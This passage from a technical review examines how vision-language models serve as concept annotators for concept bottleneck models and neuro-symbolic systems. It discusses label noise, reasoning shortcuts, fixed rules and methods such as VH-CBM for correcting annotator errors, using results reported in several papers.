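No student beats its annotator by more than 0.03, and most are worse. The CLIP row is more reliable than the others because CLIP and its student both produce graded scores. Grounding DINO and LLaVA produce yes-or-no labels, so their areas are hard to compare with those of students that produce graded outputs.

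The students that copied CLIP therefore learned concepts about as poor as CLIP's own, as one would expect if CLIP's errors are predictable from the image.

### What random mistakes do

Deliberately corrupting good labels makes label errors easier to study, because the researchers know exactly what they changed. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, using CUB and AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label independently with a fixed probability of up to 40%. In separate runs, they changed the class labels or both kinds of label at once.

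| Share of labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Corrupting the concept labels alone was almost as harmful as corrupting both kinds of labels. On CUB, a concept alignment score, which measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

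*Concepts Worth Having* reports that only about 20% of CUB's concept labels are positive. A model that marked every concept as absent would therefore be right about 80% of the time, so a concept accuracy of 85.4% is only about five points above that baseline.

The loss of accuracy was also very uneven across concepts. About 23% of concepts were susceptible, which Park and colleagues define as losing more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

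Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise obscures rare ones. Arithmetic supports the second idea. If 20 of 100 birds have a striped wing and 40% of the labels flip, 12 of those 20 keep their positive label, while 32 birds without stripes gain one. Nearly three quarters of the positive labels are then wrong. The share of concepts that are susceptible is also close to the share that a typical bird has, so many of the errors may be present features that the network no longer detects.

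Fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so a student model with unlimited data could in theory still recover every concept, but CUB's few thousand training photographs are evidently far too few.

Correcting concepts by hand did not fully repair the models either. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% task accuracy. Models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped reached 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. At 40% noise, the corrected model was therefore less accurate than the clean model without corrections, which achieved 74.3%. Corrections were not enough because the noise had also distorted the linear layer. At 40% noise, informative concepts had lost much of their weight and irrelevant ones had gained some.

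Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss, helped only modestly. It raised CUB task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40% noise.

These results look very different from those of Label-free CBM, whose CUB concepts were close to chance while its task F1 nearly matched the reference model's. The image networks and training procedures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the type of error probably matters too. CLIP makes the same error each time it scores a given image, so its scores still contain information that a linear layer can use. Independent flips are unrelated to the image and tend to lower task accuracy, whereas a VLM's consistent errors can leave it intact.

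### Why nonsense vocabularies can work

A model can classify images accurately even when its concepts have nothing to do with them. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave linear CBMs one vocabulary of random strings, such as "yeoxs", and another of terms from Roman law. The CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy with each vocabulary on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes.

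Label-free CBM computes its concepts as W_c z and its answer as W_f (W_c z), where z is the image network's embedding and W_c and W_f are matrices of learned weights. The answer is therefore Wz, with W = W_f W_c, which is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. The concept layer only limits which W are possible. The theorem by Srivastava and colleagues shows that this limit disappears for random concepts once there are as many of them as embedding dimensions.

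A shorter list can also be enough. The model needs only one useful direction in the embedding to find red pills, and it can construct one from 42 outputs in many ways, even if none of them cleanly represents "red object" or "pill".

Vocabulary size also affects comparisons between published systems. For CUB, the original Label-free CBM used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues gave all three the same 112 concepts, and their task scores were lower than in the original papers. The standard CBM did well with those 112, so they contain enough information for the task. The larger vocabularies probably helped in part by passing more of the embedding's information to the classifier.

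Tapli and colleagues propose inserting a ReLU, a non-linear function, inside the concept extractor so that the matrices no longer collapse into one. They argue that accuracy then reflects how relevant the vocabulary is. The ReLU does prevent this algebraic shortcut, but it cannot guarantee that the concepts match their names. CLIP's scores are themselves linear functions of its normalised image embedding, so a non-linear student that reproduced them perfectly would give the final layer the same directions as before, including those for random strings.

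They also propose checking a vocabulary before training. For each image, they turn the VLM's standardised scores into a probability distribution over concepts and compute its entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. A second version first averages the scores over each class. Entropy can reveal a vocabulary that doesn't suit the images, but not a mislabelled concept, because swapping the names "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

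To limit leakage, Srivastava and colleagues recommend keeping the average number of concepts per class small. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extend this restriction to count the concepts that contribute to each individual decision. They report that CBMs with concepts chosen in advance are often significantly less accurate than opaque models once researchers control for leakage. Some of the accuracy of earlier CBMs may therefore have come from information that their concepts were not supposed to carry.

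### From linear layers to fixed rules

Concept quality carries over to neuro-symbolic models more directly than task accuracy does. In all three VLM-trained students, the concept extractor finishes training before the linear layer starts, so replacing that layer with a fixed rule would not change the concepts. The answers could be much worse, though, because a fixed rule cannot compensate for wrong concepts as a learned linear layer can.

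On the red-pill task, a fixed rule could perform much worse than a learned linear layer. The natural rule for the task is "the object is red and the object is a pill". In the audit, CLIP's labels had an average recall of about 0.30 on Shapes3D. If that figure applied to both concepts and the errors were independent, the rule would recognise about 9% of red pills. Label-free CBM, which learned from the same VLM, reached a task F1 of 0.96 with a linear layer. The 9% figure is a rough estimate, since Debole and colleagues gave all their models linear layers and did not test the fixed rule.

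Fixed rules would therefore expose many of these bad concepts by producing wrong answers. They also rule out nonsense vocabularies, because random strings don't appear in traffic rules. However, concept errors that leave the task label unchanged remain hidden, and telling the annotator the label could make them more common. A VLM that knows the correct action is "stop" may report a red light, even if the image shows none, because a red light would explain the action.

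Park and colleagues found that noise distorts the linear layer, so a model can give a wrong answer even after its concepts are corrected. This problem should carry over only in part to models that use a rule written in advance, because noisy concept labels cannot change the rule. If the rule is correct and complete, correcting every wrong concept always gives the right answer, although someone still has to notice which ones are wrong.

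Probabilistic rules, unlike a linear layer, also need concept outputs that can be used as probabilities. *Concepts Worth Having* reports calibration error, which is 0 when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. LaBo's error was between 0.77 and 0.89 on the three datasets. The fully human-supervised CBM also had errors, between 0.32 and 0.38, including on Shapes3D, where its concepts were almost perfectly accurate. Even a good concept extractor may therefore need recalibrating before its probabilities are reliable enough for a system such as DeepProbLog.

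## Neuro-symbolic systems that take their concepts from a vision-language model

The CBMs in that comparison all had learned linear layers, which can compensate for bad concepts. Several recent systems instead pass a VLM's concepts to explicit logical rules. Some fine-tune the VLM on labelled images first, while others use it without extra training. None trains a separate student on the VLM's labels under fixed rules, so they don't directly test whether machine labels remove reasoning shortcuts. However, some report both concept and task accuracy, which shows how often a right answer comes with wrong concepts.

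### Fine-tuning a VLM on a few labels

An early example is NeSyGPT, which Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. The researchers fine-tune BLIP, a VLM that answers questions about images, on labelled images by turning each label into questions and answers. For a playing card labelled "Jack of Hearts", the question "which rank is this?" gets the answer "Jack", and "which suit is this?" gets "Hearts". BLIP then answers the same questions about new images. A symbolic learner uses these answers and the task labels to search for a short set of logical rules that explains as many examples as possible.

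The concept labels come with the datasets, so BLIP is trained on them instead of generating them. The table shows how many labelled images BLIP needed.

| Images | Labelled images | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 92.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Playing cards, standard deck | 52 | 98.3% |
| Playing cards, standard deck | 520 | 100% |
| Leaves of healthy and diseased crops | 380 | 88.3% |
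| Leaves of healthy and diseased crops | 3,800 | 98.7% |
| Scenes with up to ten objects (CLEVR-Hans) | 9,000 | 41.0% |
| Scenes with up to ten objects (CLEVR-Hans) | 70,000 | 93.4% |

The CLEVR-Hans figures look low partly because an image counts as correct only if BLIP gets the size, material, colour and shape of every object right.

The symbolic learner also needed few examples. With one labelled example of each digit, it found the correct rule for addition from 50 task labels. It found the rule of the card game, that the highest card in the first player's suit wins, from ten games. The system then predicted every winner correctly, even with ten players.

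These results are less favourable to VLMs than they appear, because the competing systems trained end to end received only task labels, while NeSyGPT's equal total included concept labels. FF-NSL offers a fairer comparison, since it learns rules from the outputs of an ordinary image network fine-tuned on the same kind of concept labels. It needed more labels than NeSyGPT to recognise the cards equally well, so BLIP's pre-training probably did help.

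The card game also shows that a model can predict winners correctly without identifying the suits correctly. The rule uses suits only to check whether two cards match, so a model that consistently swapped hearts and diamonds would still name every winner. We know that BLIP did not do this only because Cunnington and colleagues also checked its answers against the true cards.

On CLEVR-Hans, BLIP described 41.0% of test images without a mistake when given 9,000 labelled images, yet the system classified 86.3% of all test images correctly when it learned its rules from 250 examples. It therefore classified at least 45% of the test images correctly despite some error in their concepts. Many of these errors may be harmless for this task, such as the wrong colour for an object that the rules ignore, but they could matter under other rules.

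### Prompting instead of training

Larger VLMs can often recognise concepts without fine-tuning. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should usually prompt such models instead of training concept extractors from scratch. In their approach, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) identifies the concepts in each new input, and a hand-written program computes the answer. The only labelled data are the examples in the prompt, two to nine for most questions.

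They argue that training uses computing power on recognition skills that foundation models already have, and encourages extractors to memorise the quirks of one dataset. They also argue that because the program is the only source of supervision, extractors learn whatever concepts make it return the right answer, a problem that includes reasoning shortcuts.

Stein and colleagues compared prompting with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train an extractor through a program. The table gives the best task accuracy for each approach.

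| Task | Trained extractor | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 0.98 (Scallop) | 0.86 (GPT-4o) |
| Evaluating a handwritten arithmetic expression | 0.97 (Scallop) | 0.71 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Inferring family relationships from text | 0.40 (Scallop) | 0.79 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
| Identifying a plant from a leaf | 0.82 (ISED) | 0.51 (GPT-4o) |
| Answering questions about a scene of objects (CLEVR) | 0.75 (Scallop) | 0.90 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |

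Prompting performs better on only two of the five tasks, one of which has no images. The paper argues that the gap narrows as models grow, which is true of the Qwen models but not of every family. Llama's accuracy on leaves fell from 0.26 with 11 billion parameters to 0.18 with 90 billion, and InternVL's accuracy on arithmetic expressions fell from 0.14 with 38 billion to zero with 78 billion. All these models are now old, and current ones may well close the remaining gaps.

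The evidence on memorisation is stronger. When the images contained noise too weak to make them hard to read, accuracy on arithmetic expressions fell by 0.21 for trained extractors and by 0.06 for prompted models. For leaves, the drops were 0.11 and 0.06.

To test the third argument, Stein and colleagues checked whether Scallop's concepts were right on the questions that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini answered incorrectly. The concepts were right in 14% of these cases on CLEVR and in none on family relationships. The leaf dataset has no concept labels, so they used a study with ten participants, which gave a figure of 16%. In one example, Scallop classified a leaf's edge as finely serrated, which led to the correct species. Gemini classified the edge as smooth, and it was unclear from the photograph which was right.

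These percentages cover only the questions on which Gemini failed, so they don't measure how often Scallop's concepts are wrong overall. The program also caused some of those failures. In one of the family examples, Gemini extracted the right relationships but the program could not derive an answer from them, so Scallop could reach the right answer only by predicting a false relationship. The paper also doesn't report how often a prompted model reaches the right answer with wrong concepts. The leaf study is weak evidence too, because its participants agreed about leaf texture hardly more often than they would by chance.

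Prompting rules out one route to reasoning shortcuts, because a model that never trains on the task labels cannot adapt its concepts to them. But it can still make concept mistakes that don't change the final answer. Stein and colleagues describe a CLEVR example in which Scallop misjudged an object's size but answered correctly because the program never used that object. A prompted model could make the same kind of mistake.

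The paper accepts that small specialised models are useful where computing power is scarce, and suggests compressing foundation models into them. Training a small model on a VLM's labels is one way to do that, but the paper's experiments do not test it.

### Exact rules and more objects

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) presents VLC, a system that also prompts a VLM for concepts and leaves the reasoning to fixed rules. For an image of two handwritten numbers, the prompt contains five worked examples and asks which numbers the image shows. If the VLM answers "640, 280", VLC converts both numbers to binary and feeds them into a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT operations compiled from the rules of addition. The circuit returns 920. It has no parameters to train, so it applies the rules exactly.

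Chen and colleagues generated their tasks with rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 for studying concept quality and reasoning shortcuts. Its datasets come with the true concepts and the rules. They used three tasks:

- Addition: the VLM reads two handwritten numbers, and the circuit adds them.
- Parity: the VLM reads a row of zeros and ones, and the circuit reports whether the number of ones is odd.
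- Shapes: the VLM names the shape and colour of each object, and the circuit checks whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

They varied the number of objects in the image while keeping the rule the same. As a comparison, they fine-tuned the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, to give the final answer directly, using only images with three objects. (For addition, the counts below refer to the digits in each number.)

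| Task | Method | 3 objects | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Fine-tuned on answers | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Addition | VLC | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Parity | Fine-tuned on answers | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Parity | VLC | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| Shapes | Fine-tuned on answers | 100.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| Shapes | VLC | 96.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |

The fine-tuned VLM is better on three objects but mostly fails with more objects, which suggests that it did not learn the rule. VLC loses less accuracy because its rule is fixed, although its 60.3% on seven-digit parity is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. All of its errors come from recognition. With another VLM, InternVL3.5, VLC reached 87.4% on that task. InternVL3.5 fine-tuned on answers reached 97.7% on seven shapes, so end-to-end training does not always fail in this way.

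Using a larger VLM or fine-tuning on concept labels can improve recognition. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on the true concepts in three-object images, and the share of seven-object images in which it identified every shape and colour correctly rose from 62.4% to 85.8%. This is encouraging for anyone with a few accurate labels, but these labels again came with the dataset, not from a VLM.

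### Deliberately corrupted concepts

Chen and colleagues also tested how concept errors affect the answers. They started from the true concepts, flipped each one independently with probability p, and fed the resulting concepts to the circuit. With no flips, every answer was right. As p rose, concept accuracy and task accuracy both fell, but task accuracy never fell below concept accuracy.

This result follows largely from the design. Concept accuracy here is the share of images with every concept right, and an exact circuit always answers those images correctly. Other images can add to task accuracy when their concept errors cancel. With three binary digits and p = 0.1, all three digits are right in 72.9% of images, but the parity is right in 75.6%. The extra 2.7 points come from images with exactly two flipped digits.

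Independent flips also poorly imitate a VLM's systematic errors. The parity tasks in the paper all have an odd number of digits, so if a VLM read every zero as a one and every one as a zero, it would get every parity wrong and the rule would expose the mistake. With an even number of digits, every parity would still be right, and the mistake would be a perfect reasoning shortcut.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

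Because the circuit is exact, subtracting concept accuracy from task accuracy gives the share of images with a right answer but at least one wrong concept. The last two columns below are calculated from the figures Chen and colleagues report for seven objects, before any fine-tuning.

| Task | All concepts right | Answer right | Images with a wrong concept that still get the right answer | Right answers that rest on a wrong concept |
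|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Parity | 48.8% | 60.3% | 23% | 19% |
| Shapes | 62.4% | 92.2% | 79% | 32% |

On the addition task, almost every concept mistake leads to a wrong answer, as expected. On the shapes task, task accuracy is a poor measure of concept accuracy. For example, if an image contains a red circle and a blue circle, the answer is "no" however the VLM labels the squares.

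The scoring may exaggerate some of these gaps. If it required the VLM to list objects in a fixed order, a description with two objects swapped would count as wrong, even though the rules for parity and shapes don't depend on order.

The figures also suggest how well a rule could filter machine labels. Suppose developers used this VLM to annotate training images and discarded every image for which the circuit contradicted the task label. On addition, they would lose nearly half the images, and the rest would have correct labels. On shapes, where the VLM's answers looked best, they would keep 92% of the images, but 32% of those would still contain a mistake, compared with 38% before filtering.

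These mistakes preserve the label, but they are not necessarily reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because nobody trained the VLM on the answers. They could also be scattered, and a student might then average them out. The published averages do not show whether the VLM repeats the same mistake on similar images.

Higher task accuracy in these papers can therefore show that the concepts are good enough for one rule on one kind of image, but it is not evidence that shortcuts are gone. For NeSyGPT's cards, that evidence comes from the separate check on concepts. For addition in VLC, it comes from the rule itself, because most concept mistakes would produce a wrong sum. Under most other rules, including the traffic rules, more concept mistakes can leave the answer unchanged.

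### The driving task

The test closest to the driving example uses SDD-OIA, a set of driving images in rsbench. Like BDD-OIA, it has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions (forward, stop, left and right). The rules cover traffic lights, signs and obstacles, as well as relations between actions, such as that a car cannot stop and drive forward at once.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on the concept labels of the training images, which raised its concept accuracy from 0% to 37.33% on ordinary test images and to 31.92% on images with combinations of actions held out from training. VLC then had the highest task accuracy of the methods they compared. Prism, which uses the same VLM for recognition but a language model for reasoning, got all four actions right on only 15.6% of the ordinary test images.

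An image counts as correct only if the VLM gets all 21 concepts right, so an accuracy of 0% does not mean that it recognised nothing. A model that got each concept right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 21 right on about one image in 1,800. By the same calculation, an accuracy of 37.33% corresponds to about 95% per concept. These averages do not show which concepts are hard, and a 5% error rate would be much more worrying if the errors were concentrated on pedestrians than if they were spread over all 21 concepts.

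The figure from before fine-tuning is more relevant to machine annotation. If this VLM had labelled the training images at that stage, nearly every image would probably have had at least one wrong label. Fine-tuning reduced the errors, but it required 21 correct labels on each training image. A stronger current VLM might make far fewer errors before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that going from 3 to 32 billion parameters improved recognition on all three simpler tasks.

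### Programs and rules from language models

People write all the rules in VLC. Other systems have a language model write them, which saves work but makes errors harder to trace. ViperGPT, another method in the same comparison, has a language model write a Python program for each task. The program calls an object detector and a VLM to find the concepts and then computes the answer, so the VLM again runs at prediction time.

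In these tests, GPT-4o wrote the programs and Grounding DINO was the detector. ViperGPT answered 84.7% of the seven-object shapes questions correctly but only 0.04% of the seven-digit additions. The programs were correct for both tasks, but the detector failed to find the individual digits in the addition images. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, CodeLlama-13B, to write the programs, their logic was wrong for addition and shapes, and accuracy on addition fell to almost zero.

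Writing logical formulas directly was no easier. Qwen2.5-7B translated plain descriptions of the rules into logic, and its formulas were compared with the correct ones on every possible input. The formulas that compiled agreed on 80% of inputs for three-digit parity, 51% for driving and 0.5% for addition. A driving formula that is right on only half of the inputs is useless for checking a VLM's labels.

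Language models can also choose concepts that no image can show, as they did in some VLM-CBM vocabularies. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give similar examples in *Concept-RuleNet*, such as "presence of allergic response" for a photograph of a blood cell. To reduce this problem, their system first has a VLM list the visible features in some training images of each class. GPT-4o-mini then uses these lists to write concepts and combine up to three of them into a rule. At prediction time, a VLM estimates the probability of each concept. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its concepts, and each class gets the score of its highest-scoring rule.

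The final prediction also includes the VLM's direct guess at the class, so part of every answer bypasses the concepts, as in the version of Post-hoc CBM with a second predictor. In one example, the VLM gave the correct blood cell type a probability of 0.48 and the rules gave it 0.95, for a combined score of 0.715 with equal weights.

Sinha and colleagues tested the system on five datasets, where it mostly did better than Symbol-LLM, an earlier method that writes rules from class names alone. But some of the accuracies are very low, such as a best result of 21.4% on blood cell images with eight classes, where random guessing would give 12.5%. The test sets may also have been small. All nine accuracies in the main comparison on one satellite dataset are multiples of 1/75, which suggests about 75 test images. If so, the gain over Symbol-LLM with one of the VLMs, from 49.33% to 50.66%, was one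 more correctly classified image.

More importantly for concept quality, a VLM also judged whether the concepts were present in the images. It found Concept-RuleNet's concepts more often than Symbol-LLM's, which is good evidence that its vocabulary suits the images better. This check cannot show that the VLM recognises each concept correctly, because a concept that the VLM regularly reports in images that lack it would also pass. The rules do not guard against this error either, since the language model wrote them to fit the VLM's reports.

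### The missing experiment

The survey by Marconato and colleagues cites work by Stammer and colleagues (2024), Helff and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2026) as examples of neuro-symbolic systems that draw on foundation models. It describes the general approach as using pre-trained representations or weak concept labels from prompted VLMs and leaves the connection to reasoning shortcuts to future research.

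A direct test would use a VLM's labels to train a concept extractor under fixed rules, then score the extractor's concepts on a shortcut benchmark. A brief search found no such published experiment. One baseline in the NeSyGPT study is fairly close. Cunnington and colleagues trained BLIP under fixed rules with abductive learning, but they gave it only task labels, and it reached the 24-hour time limit on the playing-card and crop-leaf tasks.

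Another related method uses a few human labels instead of a vision-language model. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) trains a model to satisfy the rules while comparing each input with a handful of labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey that the network averages the embeddings of each concept's examples into a prototype, then assigns concepts to a new input based on its distance from the prototypes. If the concepts form separate clusters, one correct example of each can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling the whole dataset. The survey reports that the method prevented shortcuts on digit addition and two sets of simple objects, but not on BDD-OIA.

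A VLM could supply those examples, perhaps only the ones it is most confident about, but each wrong example would shift the prototype substantially. If one of five "red light" examples showed a pedestrian, the prototype would move a fifth of the way from the red lights towards that example. If the VLM mistook pedestrians for red lights in all five, the prototype would be among the pedestrians, and the whole cluster would get the wrong name.

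The missing experiment would not need much computing power. Chen and colleagues ran VLC on 3,000 three-object images in 198 to 452 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, annotating the 10,000 training images for one task would take 11 to 25 minutes. The students could be small image networks with the same architecture, each trained with one of the following kinds of supervision.

| Supervision for the student | Purpose |
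|---|---|
| Task labels and rule | Measure how often shortcuts appear without concept labels |
| VLM labels alone | Measure how closely the student copies the VLM |
| VLM labels, task labels and rule | Measure how much the rule corrects |
| True labels with random errors, task labels and rule | Check whether the VLM's errors do more harm than random ones |
| True concept labels, task labels and rule | Find the best achievable concepts |

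The random errors in the fourth row should match the VLM's rates of false positives and false negatives for each concept. Otherwise a difference between the third and fourth rows could mean only that one set of labels contained more mistakes. The VLM's input should not include the task label, although a separate run could include it to measure how much harm this causes.

At least one task should have a rule that can still give the right answer when a network makes plausible mistakes about the concepts. Parity with four digits or the driving task in rsbench would work. The driving data should ideally include many pedestrians on roads without a red light. Each kind of supervision needs many training runs, because two networks trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts.

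After training, the researchers would compare the students' concepts with the true ones separately for each combination of concepts. They would also apply a second rule, such as the one for the emergency ambulance, without retraining.

If the student in the third row performed nearly as well as the one in the last row, including under the second rule, the VLM's labels would have removed the shortcuts on that task. If it performed worse than the student with random errors and failed on the same kinds of images as the VLM, it would have inherited the VLM's systematic mistakes. Training the third-row student again with less weight on the VLM's labels would help distinguish mistakes that contradict the rule from label-preserving ones, which should persist.

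## Experiments on detecting and correcting annotator errors

Researchers have tried to correct machine labels, or limit the harm from their errors, by adding a small number of human labels, filtering the labels, training in a noise-tolerant way, combining several annotators, or using the rules themselves. Most of these experiments involve CBMs or ordinary classifiers, so conclusions about a fixed rule, such as the one in the driving task, rest partly on inference.

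### Spreading a few human labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues propose VH-CBM, short for vision-plus-human-guided CBM. People label the concepts in a few hundred images, and a statistical model extends those labels to all the others:

- A frozen image encoder, such as CLIP's, turns every image into an embedding.
- For each concept, a Gaussian process learns from the labelled images how the concept varies across the embedding space.
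- The Gaussian process then estimates the concept in every other image and reports how uncertain the estimate is.
- A linear layer learns to predict the task label from these estimates, using the whole training set.

A Gaussian process assumes that inputs close to each other have similar values. VH-CBM measures the closeness of two embeddings a and b with

K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. At a distance of ρ, K is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. Each labelled image therefore mainly affects its own neighbourhood, and an image far from all of them gets an uncertain estimate. If a concept has several exclusive values, such as the colour of a floor, the model makes their probabilities sum to 1, so evidence for a red floor lowers the probability of a blue one.

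VH-CBM replaces the VLM's labels instead of correcting them. It uses CLIP's image embeddings but not its text encoder. Debole and colleagues also ran it on embeddings from DINOv3, a network that learns from images without text (not the detector Grounding DINO).

They started with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. On CUB, that is 38,080 yes-or-no judgements instead of 537,600. Besides the three datasets from the earlier comparison, they used Derma, a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images with seven lesion types as concepts. The table shows concept F1, averaged over "present" and "absent".

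| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images labelled | 0.71% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Label-free CBM (no human labels) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM (no human labels) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Standard CBM, 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3, 340 images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
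| Standard CBM, all images | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

An extractor that marked every concept absent would score about 0.47 on Shapes3D, so Label-free CBM's 0.57 is poor and VH-CBM's 0.91 is a large improvement. On Derma, the same extractor would score about 0.46 if the seven lesion types were equally common. The two VLM-CBMs score 0.42, so their labels seem useless there.

VH-CBM beats the fully labelled CBM on Derma, and on CUB with DINOv3. However, its embeddings come from stronger networks than the small ResNet-18 used in the standard CBMs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of using fewer labels from that of the image network.

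A linear probe is a fairer comparison. It uses the same embeddings as VH-CBM and predicts each concept from a weighted sum of their coordinates. VH-CBM did better in six of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding, and the probe did about as well on CelebA and Derma with DINOv3. However, VH-CBM chose which labels to request, while the probe received random ones. When VH-CBM also received random labels, it did better in only four of the eight after 340 images. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining human labels with good embeddings, which a simpler method can also do.

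### Calibration and the choice of labels

The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. To measure it, Debole and colleagues sort the predictions by probability, keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions, and report the range of that total. VH-CBM's error is between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets. Linear probes on CLIP's embeddings do as well on Shapes3D (0.02) and almost as well on Derma (0.07), but have errors of 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB. VH-CBM's outputs are therefore promising inputs for a probabilistic rule, although the experiment used only learned linear layers.

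VH-CBM also uses its uncertainty to choose which labels to request from people. In each round, it draws 95 random images and requests labels for the most uncertain image-concept pairs, up to the number needed to label 60 images completely. On CelebA, this is 2,340 of 3,705 possible labels per round.

Choosing uncertain labels instead of random ones has a small and inconsistent benefit. After 340 images, it raised concept F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP's embeddings. With DINOv3's embeddings, it lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on three datasets and made no difference on CUB.

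### What the embeddings contain

These results support the earlier suggestion that some of CLIP's errors occur when it compares an image with a phrase. The phrase gives one fixed direction in the embedding space, and that direction can be wrong even if the image embedding contains the right information.

Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, the first equal to 1 if the object is green and the second equal to 1 if the floor is green. If the phrase "a green object" were embedded as (1, 1), a green object on a red floor and a red object on a green floor would both score 1, so no cut-off could separate them. A few labelled images would be enough to learn the correct weights, (1, 0).

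Human labels can therefore correct a systematic error that a better cut-off cannot. They can also correct label-preserving errors, because a person who sees a pedestrian will label it as one, whether or not the wrong label would have fitted the rule. These corrections work only if the embeddings distinguish the two concepts and the labelled images include the situation where the error occurs.

Random samples can miss rare situations. A random sample of 340 images has about a 3% chance of containing no dark-clothed pedestrians on a clear road if they appear in 1% of images, and a 71% chance if they appear in 0.1%.

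In the driving task, some of the human labels should go to "stop" images where the VLM and the rule agree. Labeling only images where the rule contradicts the VLM would find many errors quickly but miss every label-preserving error.

### Adding a correction to CLIP's scores

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps CLIP's scores and learns a correction to them. It reports that CLIP often attributed a bird's main colour to its whole body. For one orange and black bird, most of the highest-scoring concepts were orange body parts, such as an orange wing. The corrected model ranked a black wing and a black nape highly instead.

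For each image, the corrected concept scores are

c = z·T + v·W

Here z·T is CLIP's usual comparison of the image with each phrase, v is a second set of image features from the same encoder, and W is a matrix of learned weights. Training combines three losses:

- A concept loss compares the scores with human labels on the images that have them.
- A classification loss trains a linear layer to predict the class.
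- A contrastive loss gives two images of the same class similar concept scores and images of different classes dissimilar ones.

The contrastive loss extends the labels to unlabelled images. If one labelled cardinal has a red crown, the loss pushes the other cardinals towards the same score.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, corrected |
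|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 8 | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

The concept accuracies almost certainly don't measure the percentage of yes-or-no labels that were correct. Most of CUB's 312 concepts are absent from any given bird, so a model that marked every concept absent would score far above 24%. The accuracies are still useful for comparing the two models. With the same human labels, a fine-tuned version of LaBo classified about as well but predicted concepts less accurately, especially when labels were scarce.

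"A few labels" here means nine images for each of CUB's 200 species, or 1,800 in total. That is 30% of the training set and over five times as many as VH-CBM used. On a set of white blood cell images, the method used half of all the labels and raised accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of a network without CLIP's text scores.

I think the contrastive loss would do harm in the driving task. It relies on images of one class sharing their concepts, which is roughly true of a bird species but not of the action "stop". An image of a lone pedestrian and an image of a red light over an empty street are both labelled "stop", so the loss would make their concept scores more similar. Reasoning shortcuts come from confusing concepts in this way. Pairing images by task label is safe only if the label nearly determines the concepts.

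Like Label-free CBM's loss, the concept loss does not provide a threshold for a fixed rule to use. It applies a softmax to each image's scores before comparing them with the labels, so adding the same number to all of an image's scores does not change the loss.

### Discarding doubtful labels

Developers can also filter labels by confidence, without human help. This works if the VLM is less confident when it is wrong. VLG-CBM filters Grounding DINO's boxes this way, but *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole et al.) used the same permissive threshold throughout, so its results don't show how much a stricter filter would help.

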